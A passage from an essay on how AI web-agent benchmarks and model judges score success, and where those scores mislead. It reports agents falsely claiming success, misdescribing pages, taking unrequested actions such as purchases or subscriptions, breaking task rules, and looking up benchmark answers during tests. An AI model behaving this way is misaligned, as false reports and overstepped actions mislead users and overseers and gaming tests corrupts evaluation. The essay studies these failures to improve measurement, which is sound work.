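Choosing screenshots matters because Operator's runs often contain more than 100 of them. An older judge uses only the last screenshot, so it can miss a filter that the agent set earlier. WebVoyager's judge uses all of them, which can overload the model. Both judges' verdicts matched human judgments less often as Operator's runs grew longer, but WebJudge's agreement with humans stayed fairly high even at 80 actions.

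WebJudge does not use the agent's final message, so false claims in that message cannot influence the verdict, but the judge also cannot check an answer. If a user asks for the price of a room and the agent finds the right page but reports the wrong price, WebJudge cannot detect the error.

### Agreement is not the same as an accurate success rate

With o4-mini, WebJudge's verdicts matched human judgments on 85.7% of runs, averaged over the six agents. Its success rates differed from the human-judged rates by only 3.8 percentage points on average, because many of its mistakes cancelled out.

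For example, WebJudge disagreed with people on about 49 of Operator's 300 runs but passed only nine fewer than they did, so it must have failed about 29 runs that people passed and passed about 20 that people failed. These errors mostly cancelled out, which left the overall success rate nearly right although about one in six verdicts was wrong.

The errors don't cancel for a very good agent. If s is the true success rate, a the share of successful runs that the judge rejects and b the share of failed runs that it accepts, then:

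measured rate = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

For Operator, a is about 16% and b is about 17%. At these error rates, the judge would wrongly reject about 16% of the runs of an agent that completed every task, so the agent would score about 84%. With the error rates for Claude Computer Use 3.7, it would score 76%. WebJudge might make fewer mistakes on a better agent's runs, but a score well above 90% probably comes from a judge that is more accurate or more lenient than WebJudge.

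### Where model judges go wrong

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested model judges more widely in *AgentRewardBench*. They collected 1,302 runs by four models on five benchmarks, including WebArena and VisualWebArena, and had experts label each one. They compared 12 model judges with the experts. At least 30% of the runs that each judge passed were failures according to the experts.

Two experts labelled the same set of runs and agreed 89.3% of the time, so perfect agreement with experts is not a realistic target for a model.

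The benchmarks' own checking programs had the opposite weakness. They recognised only 55.9% of all successes, although about 84% of the runs they passed were real successes. In one WebArena task, the agent must find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that gave the right park in a full sentence failed because the program accepted only the words "Acadia National Park".

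The next table shows how much the choice of judge matters. All four columns cover the same WebArena runs. The WebJudge figures come from Xue and colleagues, who later ran their judge on this collection.

| Model acting as the agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | WebArena's program | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% | 32.1% |
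| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% | 14.5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on the same runs ranges from 31% to 64%, depending on how they are judged. GPT-4o as a judge and WebArena's program both rank Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, unlike the experts. WebJudge ranks the four models in the same order as the experts but greatly underestimates most of their success rates.

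Lù and colleagues also examined runs that a GPT-4o judge had passed by mistake, and described four common errors:

- The judge trusts the agent's account of the page. An agent had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened one in the first row but described it as the right one, and the judge accepted this.
- The judge believes a false claim of success. After several failed attempts to apply a search filter, an agent stated that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim.
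- The judge overlooks part of the request. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent only added it to the basket, but the judge wrote that it had "purchased" the cereal.
- The judge misunderstands an action. An agent found the travel time it was looking for, then reported the task as impossible instead of giving the answer. The judge passed it because the time was on the screen.

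Three of these four errors favour an agent that sounds confident or comes close to the goal. The cereal example matters particularly for shopping, because filling the basket does not complete the user's order.

Giving a judge more information did not necessarily help. When GPT-4o mini judged runs from the final screenshot, 64.5% of the runs it passed were real successes, but the share fell to 62.1% when it also received the accessibility tree.

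Similar mistakes can harm an agent's performance during a task. Pan and colleagues added a model that assessed the agent's progress after each action and decided when the task was finished. On 130 tasks, GPT-4's success rate fell from 16.9% to 13.8% when GPT-4 made the assessment, and to 8.5% when GPT-4V did. They attribute the drop partly to overconfidence about having finished.

### Newer judges

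*StructAgent* (2026) uses WebJudge's method with the open model Qwen3.5-27B. On 150 runs, this judge agreed with people 86.0% of the time, about as often as WebJudge with o4-mini did a year earlier. It wrongly passed seven runs and wrongly failed 14.

*WebRetriever* (2026) reports a much larger improvement. Its judge also examines the requests that the browser sends to the website, which can show whether a filter took effect when a screenshot does not. It agreed with people on 97.0% of the Online-Mind2Web runs by SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use, compared with 87.0% for WebJudge on o4-mini.

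Part of that gain may come from using Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is newer than o4-mini. The three agents completed only about 30% of their tasks, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with people about 70% of the time. Still, filters and sorting were Operator's most common source of error, so checking them directly is a sensible way to improve a judge.

*EverydayBench* (2026) compares GPT-5.4's judgements of everyday online work with those of two human annotators. It uses Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 agreed with the annotators about as much as they agreed with each other when scoring parts of a task against written criteria (0.628 against 0.642). Its agreement with them was further below their agreement with each other when deciding whether a web page supported an agent's claim (0.709 against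 0.810).

### Online-Mind2Web scores in 2026

Scores on Online-Mind2Web have risen sharply since the original study, but different people and models have judged them. OSU NLP Group keeps separate leaderboards for human and automatic evaluation. For automatic scores, it tells developers to use WebJudge with o4-mini and leave out anything the agent says about its own work. Many scores that companies advertise come from other judges.

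OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-5.4* that GPT-5.4 scores 92.8% working from screenshots and that the agent mode of its Atlas browser scores 70.9%, but does not name a judge alongside these figures. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a list of published scores, notes that the raw data for GPT-5.4 are not public.

The company Browser Use reports a 97% success rate for the commercial version of its agent, also called Browser Use. It ran all 300 tasks and scored them with its own model judge, which it describes as "aligned with human judges". It attributes the failures to unavailable or changed websites and ambiguous requests.

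Blink, a start-up, claims to have completed every task. It paid for human reviews from Careerflow, which has several people assess each run and then checks any disagreements. This is more careful than relying on a single model's verdict, but a perfect score requires every website to work on the day of the test and every request to be clear. Browser Use's explanation of its own failures suggests that these conditions were not always met.

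In December 2026, the research institute Ai2 released MolmoWeb 2, a family of open models that operate websites from screenshots. *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (Wiggers, 2026) presents the models as a starting point for developers who want to build their own agents. *MolmoWeb 2* (Le Fil IA, 2026), an automated news summary of the release, gives scores for several models, all judged by GPT-6 Luna.

| System | Success rate | Judge |
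|---|---|---|
| Blink | 100% | Human reviewers paid by Blink |
| Browser Use Cloud | 97% | Browser Use's own model judge |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | Not named with the score |
| MolmoWeb 2, 27B | 75.3% | GPT-6 Luna |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 70.7% | GPT-6 Luna |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.8% | GPT-6 Luna |
| MolmoWeb 2, 4B | 60.3% | GPT-6 Luna |

The last four scores are comparable, at least in how they were judged, but the table as a whole is not a reliable ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.8% here, while Steel.dev lists 90.5% for the same model working through a program called Agent Browser Protocol. The program and the judges probably both contribute to this large difference.

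Two other scores suggest that the judge alone can change a result by several percentage points. Browser Use gives 86% for Opus 4.6 with Agent Browser Protocol and 81% for an agent called TinyFish, while Steel.dev lists 90.5% and 90.0%. The developers of both agents published all 300 results, so Browser Use may have judged the same runs more strictly. Browser Use also competes with these developers, which is a reason to want a neutral judge.

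An agent's score also depends on the program built around the model. The *SeeAct* page on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists a score of 42.3% for that agent running on GPT-5. This is only about 12 points above its score in the original study, although GPT-5 is far stronger than the models available when SeeAct came out. A low score for an old agent program is therefore poor evidence about the model it runs on.

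According to Le Fil IA, MolmoWeb 2 trained on live websites while a model judge assessed each attempt. This training rewards any run the judge accepts, including some that a person would fail. If the judge used for testing makes similar mistakes, the score will overstate the improvement. People could check for this by grading a sample of the test runs.

The best agents may now be too good for this benchmark to separate them. The difference between scores of 93% and 97% is 12 tasks, far fewer than the number on which judges' verdicts have typically differed from people's. Browser Use says the field needs harder tests. On its newer set of 100 tasks, Browser Use found that Claude Fable 5 completed 80. Of the other 20 runs, the judge marked 16 as incorrect and four reached the 30-minute time limit.

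### What live testing costs

Tasks on live websites need regular repair. Pan and colleagues fixed 18 of the 542 tasks in Mind2Web-Live, or 3.3%, in three months. At that rate, about 13% would need repair in a year, close to the 12% of tasks that had expired when they first checked Mind2Web. Each repair took about half as much human work as first preparing the task.

The 47% that Xue and colleagues found in their later check is not directly comparable, because their sample did not exclude tasks with dates and they also counted tasks that were still possible but whose recordings no longer matched the site. They promise to replace any Online-Mind2Web task that stops working with one of similar difficulty, so scores from different months may be based on slightly different tasks.

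Websites also treat automated visitors differently from people. Online-Mind2Web leaves out sites protected by CAPTCHAs, so its scores are weak evidence of how an agent would perform on them. Results can also depend on where the computer is, since sites may show different content or block access in some countries. Pan and colleagues recommend testing from servers in the United States, preferably on Windows with Chrome or Firefox.

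Nobody can repeat a live run under exactly the same conditions. When Pan and colleagues ran each agent three times, the standard deviation of the task success rate was 1.1 points for GPT-4 but 4.0 points for the open model Mixtral-8x22B, whose average was only 17.3%. Both the models and the websites contribute to this variation, and it's impossible to tell from the scores how much comes from each.

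Saved screenshots and actions let other people judge a run again later, but they don't show what a different click would have done.

Princeton's page for SeeAct lists the cost of the GPT-5 test as $171. The *Online Mind2Web Leaderboard* warns that an accounting error doubled some of its reported costs, so the true figure may be nearer $86. Neither amount is large for a research group, but having people review 300 runs adds to the cost, as does having someone watch the agent if it could place real orders.

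## What a success rate says about agency in real use

A success rate describes how an agent did on one set of test runs. People usually want to use it to judge something broader, such as whether they could leave the agent to book their travel or handle an order. How well the rate supports that judgment depends on what the tests leave out and how accurately they score what they include.

### When a score supports a conclusion

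A score is valid for a conclusion if it is good evidence for it, so the same score can be valid for one conclusion and not another. If two agents get 45% and 55% of Mind2Web steps right under identical conditions, that is decent evidence that the second better predicts what the annotators did. It is much weaker evidence that the second would complete more tasks on live websites, where Zheng and colleagues found a very different ranking.

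*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names two conditions a benchmark should meet. It has task validity if agents with the target ability can solve the tasks and agents without it cannot. It has outcome validity if a pass means the agent completed the task. The paper turns these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

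Some of the flaws were large. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, because the right response to an impossible request was to leave the bookings unchanged. WebArena's checks overestimated agents by only 1.4% to 5.2%. OSWorld, a test of computer use, underestimated agents because changes to websites had broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

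The audit did not include Mind2Web or MMInA, but the same checks apply to them. Under the checklist, a keyword test should handle words such as "not" and reject answers that list every option. MMInA's `must_include` does neither, so an answer that names both office chairs can pass. Mind2Web, by contrast, rejects correct actions that differ from the recording.

Even a benchmark that met both conditions would show only that an agent has the ability tested. To conclude that the agent can act for people on the web, we would also need to know whether it can handle other websites and vaguer requests, what else it does while completing a task, and whether it would succeed if it tried the same task again later.

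### Websites and requests outside the tests

Deng and colleagues say that a general web agent "shall work on any website on the Internet". Their evidence comes from 137 popular sites, chosen by US traffic and mostly in English. The test of unfamiliar websites within familiar domains uses just ten. Adding tasks on those ten sites would make the score for them more precise, but it would add little evidence about how well an agent would work on the website of a Brazilian bank or a small town's library.

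The requests are also unusually clear. Mind2Web reworded some of them to fit the recordings, and Xue and colleagues left ambiguous ones out of Online-Mind2Web. A person who asks for "a flight to Rome next weekend" may not have said which airport to leave from or how much they want to spend. A good assistant would ask, but none of these benchmarks gives credit for asking.

Mind2Web was a large step towards realism when the alternatives were simplified pages or a few simulated sites. Xue and colleagues credit crowdsourcing and careful checking for the realism and variety of its tasks. They also told agents to avoid Google, to isolate the skill of navigating a website. A task behind a CAPTCHA that agents aren't allowed to solve measures the site's defences more than the agent's skill. These are good reasons for the exclusions, but the resulting score covers only the errands that remain, and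 nobody knows what share of people's actual errands those represent.

Newer benchmarks fill some of the gaps. The 20 applications in WebArena-Pro include email, personal finance and a password manager, all of which require an account. But Kerboua and colleagues' test program logs in before the agent starts, so the benchmark covers work done inside an account but not the login.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents cope when websites go wrong. Its benchmark, BreakingWeb, has 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites. An agent attempts each task once on the normal site and once on a version with a fault, such as a slow network, a temporary server error, a decoy record or a "Saved" message when nothing was saved. The request and the conditions for success stay the same, and a competent user can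 work around every fault.

| Who attempted the tasks | Normal site | Site with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1% | 15.2% |
| People, first attempt | 76.4% | 66.4% |
| People, second attempt | 80.7% | 75.0% |

On the normal sites, the best agent succeeded almost as often as people did on their first attempts. When the sites had faults, it was about 22 points behind. The comparison is rough because people attempted only 140 tasks, but the agents' success rates clearly fell much more than people's did. A test using only sites without faults would have missed most of this difference.

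How much the difference matters depends on how often real sites misbehave. If a share f of tasks runs into a fault like these, the expected success rate is:

(1 − f) × normal rate + f × rate with faults

If f were 10%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate would fall only from 72.1% to 69.3%. Yin and colleagues designed the faults to be realistic but do not estimate how common each one is, so their results show a weakness but not how much it would affect an ordinary user.

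### What else the agent did

A pass or fail at the end of a run usually records only whether the agent reached the goal. Along the way, the agent might also have bought something, sent a message, shared private data or changed an account setting without being asked. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) lists all of these as unintended actions that agents can take on ordinary tasks.

The "unintended transaction" category in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* covers subscriptions as well as purchases, so an agent that accepted a free trial while looking for a price could also fall under the paper's definition.

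These side effects are hard to score with a list of requirements written in advance, because nobody can list every way a run might go wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives examples of adding unrequested items to a basket and enrolling the user in a service. It proposes a separate review of the whole run that looks only for unrequested actions with real consequences.

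Mind2Web carries out no actions and MMInA checks only answers and addresses, so neither records side effects.

BreakingWeb checks for some side effects. Each task lists the changes the agent has to make and the data it must leave alone. One task is to mark all five unread invoice emails as read. An agent that marks only four fails, and so does one that marks all five along with an unrelated message. Yin and colleagues can check this because they run the websites and can read the database afterwards. On a live website, researchers see only what the site shows them, so unwanted changes are hardest to detect in the benchmarks with the most realistic websites.

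Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, measured whether agents follow rules while they work. They attached 3,057 rules to 375 tasks in three business applications. One rule requires the agent to ask before deleting a customer record, and another forbids it to invent a bank account number when filing expenses. Some tasks lack necessary information, and the agent can consult the user instead of guessing. The main measure, completion under policy, counts a task only if the agent finishes it without breaking any rule:

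completion under policy = (tasks completed with no rule broken) / (all tasks)

Three openly available agents completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a breach. The share completed without a breach was 18.2% for tasks with one rule and 7.1% for tasks with five or more. Tasks with many rules may also be longer or harder, which could explain some of the drop.

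The measure counts every breach the same, whether the agent skipped a confirmation or deleted the wrong record. Ordinary success rates likewise count every failure the same. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that an agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a user's credit card details. They used a language model to help search the records of test runs and found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card.

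Benchmark makers have limited what agents can do and, in some live tests, had a person watch them, partly to protect other people. These precautions are sensible, but the success rate does not show how often the observer had to step in. This matters because an agent is less useful if someone has to stop it from placing an order.

### False reports of success

A success rate counts a failed run the same way whether the agent reports the failure or claims success. A user who knows the agent failed can try again or do the task another way, but a user who is wrongly told that a hotel is booked may not find out until they arrive.

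In BreakingWeb, agents often declared a task finished when it was not. When they declared a run with faults finished, it had failed between 54% and 85% of the time, depending on the model. About three quarters of the six agents' failures were runs they had wrongly declared finished.

In 504 of the 3,114 runs, the site was designed to return an apparently successful response without making the change, and 70% of these runs failed. Those roughly 350 failures could explain at most about a quarter of the premature endings. In the rest, the agent stopped too early for some other reason. Reloading the page to check for the change would have exposed many of the false confirmations.

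Other studies find the same problem outside web navigation. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on 361 computer tasks. The stronger one, built on the model qwen3.7-plus, solved 290 of them. It claimed success 331 times and was wrong 64 times, so 80.7% of its claims were true. The weaker one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved 113 tasks, and only 44.9% of its claims were true. But the weaker agent declared failure 142 times, while the stronger one never did. Because the two models also differ in training, the comparison does not support *CURA*'s conclusion that greater capability removed the agent's willingness to report trouble.

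*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents that explicitly signal completion falsely reported success in 75.8% of their failures on AppWorld, which tests agents on tasks in personal apps. Easier tasks had higher rates of false success because agents claimed to be done after exploring very little.

Success rates can reward overconfidence, because some guesses turn out to be right and wrong ones carry no penalty. AssistantBench, a set of web research questions, includes an instruction not to guess. According to Kapoor and colleagues, this instruction lowered the accuracy of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, which sometimes found enough information to answer correctly but didn't answer because it was unsure.

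Xue and colleagues' model judge ignores the agent's final message, so false claims of completion cannot inflate the success rate. But these claims also go uncounted, although the final message may be the only part of a run that a user reads. Researchers who already have a verdict on each run could easily report how many completion claims were true. Some developers now do something similar. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic's safety reports for its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" as a misaligned behaviour in coding.

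### Succeeding every time

Most scores in this field come from one run per task. Suppose an agent completes 80 tasks out of 100. It may complete those 80 every time and the other 20 never. Or it may have an 80% chance on each task, so a second run would produce a different set of successes. An agent of the first kind is much more useful, because its user can learn which tasks to give it.

Repeated runs tell the two apart. Levy and colleagues define all-pass@k as the share of tasks that an agent completes in every one of k runs. Over four runs, the first agent would still score 80%. If its runs are independent, the second would score:

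0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 0.41, or 41%

To complete a task four times in a row with 90% probability, an agent needs a success rate of about 97.4% on each run. Such consistency matters most for repeated errands that nobody checks, such as a weekly grocery order. For a single task whose result is easy to check, a user may accept an agent that succeeds on the second try.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model got credit for a family only if it was consistently right across repeated tries and all four variants, the five models' average fell to 85.8%.

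This is still better than independent errors would predict. Each family has four variants with four tries each, so a model that independently got each of the 16 answers right 97% of the time would get all 16 right in only about 61% of families. The errors must therefore cluster in certain families. The questions were also harder than typical easy ones, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once. The models are probably more reliable on everyday easy questions.

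The exam consists of single questions, so it does not measure web agents. An agent takes many steps, which gives it more chances to make a mistake but also chances to notice and correct one.

In BreakingWeb, GPT-5.4-mini passed 33.1% of tasks on the normal sites and failed 68.0% of those when a fault was present. It therefore passed about 10.6% of all tasks both times. Its overall pass rate with faults was 15.2%, so it passed the remaining 4.6%, or about 24 tasks, only when a fault was present. The same calculation gives about 13 tasks for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A fault is unlikely to make a task easier, so most of these reversals probably come from chance differences between runs.

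Yin and colleagues also found that, when the site had a fault, agents failed on 39.6% to 68.0% of the tasks they had solved on the normal site. Given these reversals, agents would fail some of those tasks on a second attempt even without a fault, so the faults did not cause all of the failures. The average fall of 22.9 points in the overall pass rate does not have this problem.

Cost is the usual reason for running each task only once. Kapoor and colleagues put the average cost of one evaluation on Online-Mind2Web at over $450, and skipped Claude Opus 4.1 because they expected it to cost about $20,000. But researchers can get a fair idea of how consistent an agent is by running 50 of the 300 tasks four times each, which takes 200 runs, fewer than one pass through the whole benchmark. Repeating tasks is even cheaper on Mind2Web's saved pages because there are no websites to operate or restore.

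### Test answers in training data

An agent can score higher without being better at using websites if the test answers are public. Its model may have learned them in training, or the agent may look them up online during the test. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on AssistantBench in which an agent came across the answers online, either on Hugging Face or in a research paper. They also discovered, after paying for the runs, that an agent program supplied with τ-bench had examples from the benchmark in its prompt, and they had to discard the results.

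MMInA is exposed to both risks because its task files and reference answers are on Hugging Face. The questions it reuses from WebQA have been public since 2022. The test sets for the multimodal version of Mind2Web are on a public dataset page, so they are more exposed than the original Mind2Web test sets.

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) criticise agent benchmarks in general for having inadequate held-out test sets, or none, which allows developers to build agents that rely on shortcuts. Mind2Web does comparatively well because it holds out entire websites and domains, but this protects only against training on its own recordings.

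A model can be exposed to benchmark data without memorising it, and the scores give some reason to doubt that memorisation is widespread. A model that had memorised Mind2Web's recordings would know which of several valid routes the annotator took, so it should score far higher than an agent that has to guess. The recent systems covered earlier still get only about half of the steps right. On MMInA's shopping tasks, the same model's score varied widely between studies, but a model that had memorised the answers should do well in all of them. This evidence rules out wholesale memorisation by these models, but a few points gained from memorisation could easily go unnoticed.

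To test more clearly whether an agent had already seen MMInA's questions, researchers could write a new counterpart for each of 100 tasks, asking about a different product in the same shop, and compare the agent's results on the two sets. If the new questions are equally hard, a much lower success rate on them would suggest that the agent had seen the old ones. Live tests are less vulnerable to this problem, because knowing a route recorded in 2023 is little help on a website that has since changed.

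### One score for a whole system

A success rate measures a model together with its instructions, its tools, the form in which it receives pages, and the limits on each run. BreakingWeb shows how much the form of the page can matter. Yin and colleagues ran three models in two set-ups, one that supplied pages as text and one that supplied only screenshots. The table gives their success rates on the normal sites.

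| Model | Pages as text | Screenshots only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 33.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best of the three with text, and Claude Opus 4.7 is the best with screenshots. GPT-5.4 scores low with screenshots, although OpenAI reports a 92.8% success rate for the same model on Online-Mind2Web, also using screenshots. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the tasks, software and judging all differ, but either one alone would give a very misleading idea of what GPT-5.4 can do.

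Similarly, on WebArena-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 30.3% of tasks in a standard browser-testing program, where it could take in audio and video directly, and 48.0% in OpenCode, a general program for coding agents. Kerboua and colleagues warn that such differences generally cannot be attributed to the model or the program alone.

Testing every model in the same program can still favour one company's models. On Online-Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in Browser Use and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. Higher reasoning settings did not reliably improve accuracy, which stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons across several benchmarks.

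Some differences are outside the researchers' control. Kapoor and colleagues report that providers sometimes replace a model without changing the name developers use to access it, so a later test may use a different model. On AssistantBench and two non-web benchmarks, agents encountered a crashing browser, a missing file or another technical barrier in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The barrier did not necessarily cause the failure, but it makes it less certain that the model did.

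Costs vary as widely as scores. On WebArena-Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 in the standard program completed about 76 of 300 tasks for roughly $800, or over $10 per completed task. GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenAI's Codex program completed about 187 for $166, or 89 cents each. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code had exactly the same success rate as GPT-6.1 Sol but cost about $2.06 per completed task, a difference that the success rate doesn't show.

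### What narrow tests are good for

Much of this criticism assumes that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will do in real use. Kapoor and colleagues argue in *AI Agents That Matter* that benchmarks serve two groups with different needs. Model developers want to know whether a change improved a model, while product developers want to know which agent suits a particular application. A narrow test with fixed tasks can be very useful to model developers even if it is of little use to product developers.

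A test can also rank agents correctly even when its success rates are inaccurate. The six agents in BreakingWeb finished in the same order with and without faults, although all of them did much worse with faults. A developer who tested them only on the normal sites would have overestimated every one but still picked the best. Rankings can change from one test to another, as the live tests of Mind2Web tasks showed, so the safest comparisons are between agents built and tested in the same way.

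Offline tests are especially useful for finding where an agent goes wrong, because every version of the agent faces the same pages. Röder and colleagues gave GPT-4o a written list of elements to choose from, instead of asking it to describe an element in its own words. The right element was then among those it considered at 83.8% of steps, up from 74.4%. When the agent worked on the right section of the page, it produced the correct action 69.6% of the time, up from 62.9%. But its final accuracy fell from 54.3% to 51.0%.

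The results for each stage show why GPT-4o did slightly worse with the list. Models given the list tended to propose an action for nearly every section of a page, an average of 3.91 proposals from five sections, so the agent had more wrong proposals to choose from. A single success rate would have shown only the slight drop, while the stage-by-stage results suggest keeping the list and improving the final choice.

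Splitting tasks into types can be just as informative. On WebArena-Pro, an agent using the open model Gemma 4 31B completed 38.2% of single-site tasks but 13.5% of those that span several applications. For Claude Code with Opus 5.5, the figures were 65.7% and 55.2%. Nearly every agent in the original MMInA tests failed at moving between sites. The best current agents still do worse on tasks that require it, but they now complete more than half of them.

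Low scores on an easy test can also be more informative than high ones. If an agent repeatedly fails to submit a flight search on MMInA, and the website and the checking program are both working, the agent is not ready to book flights. An agent that submits the search may still be unable to finish the booking.
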